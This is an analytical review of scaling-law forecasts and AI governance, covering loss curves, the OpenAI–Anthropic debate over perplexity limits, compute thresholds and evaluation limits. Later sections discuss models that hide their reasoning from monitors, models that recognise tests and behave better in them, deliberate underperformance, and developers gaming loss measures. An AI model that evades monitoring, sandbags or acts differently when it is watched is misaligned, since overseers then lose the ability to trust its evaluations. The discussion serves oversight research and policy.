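Forecast errors on single tasks evidently largely cancel out, whether or not errors on individual questions do. But the smallest errors are probably partly due to luck. One model with 1.4 billion parameters accounts for about 91% of the compute behind the forecast, and without it, the error for RedPajama grows from 0.05% to 10.64%.

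The choice of tasks also helped. Gadre and colleagues started with 46 tasks and kept the 17 on which at least one model of 154 million parameters scored at least 10 points above chance. This filter is a reasonable way to remove noise, and they report that adding tasks near chance does not invalidate the results. But it also removes the tasks on which small models score near chance, where an emergent ability would appear.

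Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined each of the 46 tasks separately. Scores on only 18 (39%) improved smoothly enough to follow the expected law. On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or climbed abruptly. The researchers sorted the curves into these categories without stating a numerical cut-off, so another reader might count a few differently.

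The two findings are compatible because one concerns the average of a selected group of tasks and the other concerns single tasks. CommonsenseQA, for example, is one of the 17 tasks in the predictable average, even though its scores rise and fall in the re-analysis. A developer can use the average to forecast whether a model will be better overall, but not to forecast one particular ability, because the average forecast can be good even when the forecast for a single task misses by 80%.

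The 39% figure does not establish a general rate. All the models had fewer than seven billion parameters, and some of the tasks without a trend may have been too hard for them. The experimental set-up also matters. Lourie and colleagues compared ten of the tasks with results from another group's models, which showed a clean scaling law for CommonsenseQA. The two groups had used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the other group's results because those models covered too narrow a range of loss.

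The text used to measure the loss can change the conclusion. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, models pretrained on RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than models pretrained on C4 when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code, the order reversed. A law that relates loss to a task score therefore needs to specify the text on which the loss is measured.

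Gadre and colleagues' success with over-training is limited to models that were not fine-tuned, and they list the effect of over-training after fine-tuning as an open question. Springer and colleagues' one-billion-parameter model performed worse after fine-tuning once its pretraining went somewhere beyond 2,300 tokens per parameter. Gadre and colleagues' most over-trained model had 640.

### Forecasts with the data held fixed

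The best recent evidence for predictability comes from Krajewski and colleagues at Apple, who skip the loss and fit accuracy directly to compute:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

*Q* is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero, and *A* and *α* are fitted separately for each benchmark. If ten times more compute raises accuracy from 50% to 70%, −log *Q* falls by about half, from 0.693 to 0.357. Another tenfold increase halves it again and gives 83%. With ten times less compute than at 50%, the formula gives 26%, and with a hundred times less, 7%. The curve is S-shaped, with gains that are slow at first, faster in the middle and slow near the top, so a single formula can describe what might look like a sudden improvement.

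Krajewski and colleagues trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted the formula on runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations. On runs with up to 6.7 times more compute, its predictions for twelve benchmarks were off by two percentage points on average. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. In a separate comparison, forecasts that first predicted the loss and then used it to predict the score were off by 4.4 to 4.7 points on average, against 1.5 for the direct formula. The researchers attribute this to errors in the first fit that grow in the second.

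These are good results for single benchmarks, but they depend on several conditions. The main fits keep the ratio at 20 tokens per parameter, although an extended formula handles other ratios nearly as well. They leave out runs that score less than five points above chance, so a forecaster has to wait until models pass that threshold on a task. The data mixture is also fixed at 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics. With training on C4 alone, the law still held on eight general benchmarks, but the models did no better than chance on code and mathematics.

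Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, varied the data and the other training choices separately. They plotted loss on general text against loss on benchmark answers for over 6,000 checkpoints. Changing the pretraining data shifted the curve substantially, but it barely moved when they changed the model's size, tokenizer or optimiser settings, or replaced the usual transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture. They conclude that two models with the same pretraining data and similar loss will perform about equally well on downstream tests.

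However, they use "performance" to mean the loss on the correct answer, which is the first step in the multiple-choice calculation, before the wrong answers matter. Their curve fits ARC Challenge well even for Mamba models that never beat chance on it. They also did not fine-tune the models. Han and colleagues' weight-decay experiments suggest that the equivalence can fail after fine-tuning, since models with slightly worse loss did better once fine-tuned.

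Lourie, who led the sceptical re-analysis, now accepts a version of this rule. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) assume that models pretrained on the same data have equal capabilities if they have equal perplexity. They use the rule to compare model designs, and say that research on data probably needs other methods.

Loss on general text predicts benchmark accuracy poorly when models are trained on different data. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families on six hard benchmarks. The rank correlation between loss on web text and accuracy averaged only 0.36. They then ran each model on expert solutions and measured, for example, how often the expert's next token was among the model's top choices. A weighted combination of such measures had a rank correlation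 of 0.81 with accuracy on benchmarks not used to choose the weights.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) train a small neural network to forecast accuracy instead of fitting a fixed formula. They trained it on 144 runs covering six model sizes and 24 datasets. Given the scores from the first 20% of a new run, it predicts the rest. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve fitted to the loss, even though the researchers gave that curve the true future loss. About 90% of the improvement came from using past accuracies and the rest from the losses on individual tokens, while the average loss added nothing. The network also estimates its own uncertainty fairly well, with 77.6% of the results falling inside its 80% ranges.

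The designs differ from Isik and colleagues' in what they vary and what they hold fixed.

| Study | What varies | What stays fixed | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isik and colleagues | Amount of pretraining text along each curve; language and translation data between curves | Model size and text mixture within each curve | Translation score after fine-tuning |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Model size and tokens | Data mixture and training recipe | Benchmark accuracy before fine-tuning |
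| Mayilvahanan and colleagues | Data, architecture, size and settings, compared separately | Data and architecture within each curve | Loss on the correct answer before fine-tuning |
| Hu and colleagues | Data, size and model family between runs | The run whose early scores the network sees | Later accuracy on classification tasks, before fine-tuning |

Keeping the data mixture constant is not enough for a reliable forecast. Isik and colleagues did so along each curve, and the French scores still reversed. The data must also suit the task, and Krajewski and colleagues' fits include only benchmarks on which the models had already risen well above chance. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' curves could not have revealed the reversal because they predict loss, which behaved as expected in the French experiments. Hu and colleagues' network can in principle predict a decline, since no formula forces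 its forecasts upwards. But the French scores looked normal early on, so the network would need to have learned from similar declines in other runs, and nobody has trained it on translation or on fine-tuned models.

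## Observations of frontier models and the consequences for governance

The controlled experiments used models much smaller than the ones that concern regulators. Developers long treated the loss figures for their largest models as trade secrets, but in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a loss curve. Senior scientists at the two companies disagree about whether the industry should use loss to decide when to stop and check.

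### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, opened the exchange on 22 November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI techniques merely harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. Progress on that process is therefore the thing to track. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, lists the practical advantages Pachocki sees in loss. Loss sums up many abilities in one number and, unlike benchmarks, does not saturate. It may also give warning of abilities that nobody has tested for, and developers can measure it before the riskier later stages of training.

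OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a held-out part of its own computer code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and roughly seven times faster after that, by about 0.156 a year. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model, has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.732.

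Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. At the recent rate, loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months, compared with almost a year and a half at the earlier rate.

Pachocki also expects models at that level to be harder to audit and quicker to notice when they are being tested. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes at length the proposal for "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One such milestone could be a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

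The acceleration may be partly an artefact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this and that OpenAI admits its held-out dataset is small. One worry is that recent models train on more code, so their loss on code could fall faster than their loss on other text. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture across 19 open-weight models and found that the choice of text hardly affected the relation between loss and capability. But nobody has published the same comparison for OpenAI's models.

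### Equal loss, unequal capabilities

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 paper on scaling laws, replied for the company on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool and agrees that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He shares the aim of avoiding recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) without human oversight. He disagrees about using loss as the basis for a limit.

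Kaplan's main objection is that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. In this later stage, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems, a grader rewards successful attempts, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers measure pretraining loss before this stage begins, so reinforcement learning cannot change it.

The table lists the examples 机器之心 took from Kaplan's article. The capability score is Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale.

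| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from work done after pretraining.

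Reinforcement learning probably does not account for the whole gain. Models such as o1 and o3 also use more computation on each question, because they write long chains of thought before they answer. Reinforcement learning taught them to use that computation well, and the table does not show how much of the gain came from the training and how much from the extra computation.

Isik and colleagues found that French translation scores fell while cross-entropy improved, whereas these models' scores rose while loss barely changed. They fine-tuned on example translations and did not study reinforcement learning, so neither result explains the other. A developer can detect the gains from reinforcement learning by measuring capability after that stage. Measuring loss at a later stage would not have helped with French, because Isik and colleagues already measured cross-entropy on the translation task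 after fine-tuning. For a regulator, missing the gains from reinforcement learning is the more dangerous mistake because it allows a more capable model to pass a loss limit. A reversal like the French one would only make the limit stricter than necessary for that skill.

Over longer periods, loss and capability have improved together, but not at a fixed rate. Between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the loss fell from 0.250 to 0.248 and the score rose by 4.7 points. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the loss fell about five times as much, to 0.237, and the score rose by 4.8 points. Anthropic's best internal model in November had a loss of 0.225 and a score of 186.3, almost seven points above Fable 5.2.

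### How far a loss limit would slow progress

Ivanov estimated how much models improve when their loss does not. For the 19 downloadable reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, Ivanov fitted

$$\text{score} = a - bL + ct$$

where *L* is the base model's loss, adjusted for differences in how models split text into tokens, *t* is the release date in years, and *a*, *b* and *c* are fitted constants. The estimate of *c* is 6.9, so at a fixed loss the capability score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era. The first figure is 52% of the second, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, Ivanov concludes, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

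Even that may be too hopeful. Claude Sonnet gained 10.5 points in the eight months from version 3.5 to version 3.7, or about 16 a year, with no change in loss. The comparison is rough because Kaplan chose that example to show a large effect and the two indices differ slightly. But a cap would give every developer a reason to move staff and computing power into reinforcement learning, and Ivanov's data come from a period without one. Ivanov also doubts that the estimate would hold under a cap.

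Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think today's base models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with later training. They also warn of an overhang, in which companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them. Capabilities could then jump if somebody stole those methods or a company broke the agreement. They still support the proposal, because a delay is valuable even if some of the progress returns later, and because amending an imperfect standard is easier than creating a new one.

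### Gaming the measure and shifting the risk

Kaplan also objects that a developer can make its model's loss look worse with almost no downside. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every word with a Z in it, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that, but according to 机器之心, Kaplan has subtler changes in mind, such as a different learning-rate schedule at the end of pretraining or a training objective other than predicting the next token.

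Published experiments give this objection some support. When Yano and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, their models could look worse before fine-tuning but still did better after it. Han and colleagues got a similar result by raising weight decay. A developer could adopt either method for sound technical reasons, so an auditor would struggle to call it cheating. Kaplan argues that capability scores are harder to deliberately lower, because a developer would have to make its product worse or lie about the results.

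Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies because their tokenizers differ. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models each have a total loss of 900 on the same page, but one tokenizer cuts the page into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,500, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.60, even though they predict the page equally well. Dividing total loss by the number of characters removes this distortion. The models must also be tested on the same text, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. Until someone does, the two companies' curves show only how each company's own results have changed over time.

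Kaplan's last objection is that if a limit stops developers from improving pretraining, they will apply heavier reinforcement learning to smaller base models. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments (practice tasks with automatic grading), and a mistake in one grader can reward bad behaviour. Kaplan cites an automated audit for misaligned behaviour, in which lower scores are better, as evidence that stronger base models are safer. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2, the strongest, scored 2.67.

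That is weak support, as Kaplan partly concedes. It comes from only four models, all from one company, and Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being evaluated, so it may have behaved better for that reason. OpenAI has contrary evidence that as loss falls, its models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan answers that the monitoring models will improve too. The central disagreement is over whether a strong base model with hidden reasoning is more dangerous than a weaker one with heavy reinforcement learning, and neither company has compared the two directly.

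Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and records of how much AI speeds up AI research and how much of that work humans still oversee. Larsen and colleagues also see a loss limit as one possible part of a larger scheme. Pachocki's proposal already refers to "other measurements", so the two companies' positions are closer than they seem from their arguments about loss.

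### Forecasts from released models

Outsiders without access to a developer's training runs can still forecast capabilities from models already on the market. Prescriptive scaling, one such method, plots benchmark scores against pretraining compute and fits a curve near the top of the scores at each level of compute. The curve estimates what a developer could attain with a given compute budget and current post-training methods. This is useful to regulators, who need to know what the best model could do more than what a typical one does. When researchers fitted such curves to older models in 2026 and tested them on newer ones, the curves remained accurate for most tasks, but in mathematics the attainable scores at a given level of compute kept rising. A likely reason is that mathematical answers are easy to check automatically, which makes the subject well suited to reinforcement learning.

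In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast the performance of agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Some of the team worked at Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour. They compared six forecasting methods on past data. The simpler methods predict a benchmark score directly from compute or release date. The others first predict an intermediate measure, such as a chatbot's Elo rating, which is based on people's votes between pairs of answers. For their main forecasts, they used release date to predict Elo rating, then used Elo rating to predict benchmark score.

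In February 2025 Pimpale and colleagues predicted that at the start of 2026, agents with simple tools would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and the best agents would solve 87%. In November 2025 Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the highest results at the time. The same model solved about 74% with a minimal set of tools. The forecast was therefore about six points too high for the best agents and about twenty points too low for simple ones. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they left out recent gains from using more computation when running a model.

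A six-point error is respectable for a forecast made almost a year ahead. But the forecast also implied a 33-point gap between a simple set-up and an expert one, and the real gap was about 7. This second error may matter more for safety, because a regulator who relied on the forecast would have overestimated how much skill a user needed to get the most out of a model.

### Compute thresholds

Legislators have chosen compute as their measure. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶. By the 6*ND* rule, 10²⁶ operations would be enough to train a model with 200 billion parameters on about 83 trillion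 tokens.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter because compute correlates with capability, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can verify it. They do not think compute should determine which safeguards a model needs. A model above the threshold would be subject to notification and testing, and the test results would guide any further requirements. On this view, occasionally including a harmless model does little damage, but missing a dangerous one is a serious problem because nobody examines models below the threshold.

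*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) explains how a model trained below a compute threshold can match one trained above it. Developers increasingly get better results by letting a model compute for longer when it answers. They cannot report the amount of this computation in advance because it depends partly on the customer.

A more direct challenge came in December 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), McCandlish clarified that the figure includes training after pretraining, which matters in California because the law there counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. A commenter replying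 to backslashN points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Fable, to have used more.

Better algorithms explain much of this. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run, even if it put no limits on its research. Compute is still important, but much of it goes into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

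Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers, which McCandlish expects to cover more Claude models. Lowering the threshold restores the filter for a while. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third every year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about two years. Heim and Koessler's argument therefore still supports a threshold, provided that legislators keep lowering it and have another way to cover capable models below it. The EU has one, since the Commission can designate a model on other grounds, including its capabilities.

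The same trend threatens international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN worries that such plans assume small, unmonitored clusters will stay harmless for years. How soon those clusters become dangerous depends on how much compute the most worrying abilities require, and nobody has published a reliable figure for that.

### Testing during and after training

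Capability evaluations measure capabilities more directly than compute or loss does, but their usefulness depends on when they are run. Many rules and company policies focus on public release. In November 2026, Anthropic was already using its strongest model internally and had no release date for it, so a test tied to release would have come too late for any risk from internal use. Kaplan supports a cooling-off period of some days between the end of training and a model's first use in AI research, which would give evaluators time to test it.

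Testing during pretraining would give more warning, but tests of a raw checkpoint cannot replace tests of the finished model. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, yet their final scores differed by 22 points. Fan and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between benchmark results before and after fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning did not include reinforcement learning.

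Fine-tuning and scoring occasional checkpoints, as Isik and colleagues did, could narrow that gap. This is an inference from their method, since their paper makes no policy proposal. A developer worried about cyberattacks, for instance, could use the method as follows.

1. Before training starts, choose a set of security tasks and a score at which stronger safeguards become necessary.
2. At regular intervals, copy the current checkpoint, lower its learning rate briefly so that it resembles the end of a run, and give every copy the same fine-tuning and a short course of reinforcement learning.
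3. Score each copy with good tools and plot the scores against the number of pretraining tokens.
4. Pause for a full evaluation when the projected score, plus a safety margin, reaches the chosen level.

The margin has to cover both error in the projection and whatever the full course of later training adds. Even with a fixed recipe, the formula that Krajewski and colleagues used missed by up to 5.6 points on a single benchmark. The effect of later training could be far larger, and the developer can estimate it only from earlier models.

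A low score on such a check should not be enough to clear a model as safe. Isik and colleagues wanted to choose data, and for that purpose a score that stops improving is a reason to stop adding the same text. In a safety check, a low score may mean only that the fine-tuning was too weak to bring out the ability, or that the developer has not yet added the relevant data. Lourie and colleagues found that most individual tasks do not follow a smooth scaling law, which is another reason to use the check to warn of possible danger rather than to forecast capabilities.

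### The limits of evaluations

Full evaluations of finished models have weaknesses of their own. They cover only the abilities someone thought to test, which is why Pachocki wants a general measure alongside them. Their results also depend on how hard the evaluator tries to draw out a model's abilities. An evaluator with basic tools may report a lower score than a determined user could get, and a developer that must keep its model's score under a limit has little reason to try hard. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors train models further to bring out abilities a company has hidden.

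A model that recognises a test may behave well in it but not outside it. Such recognition most directly affects tests of conduct, as with Fable 5.2 in Anthropic's audit, but it could also affect tests of ability if a model deliberately underperforms.

The number of attempts also limits what an evaluator can conclude from a clean result. A model with a 3% success rate at a dangerous task would fail 100 independent attempts in a row about 5% of the time, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is 0.048. An evaluator who sees 100 failures can therefore rule out rates above roughly 3% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. At a rate of 1%, a user who made 1,000 attempts would succeed about ten times.
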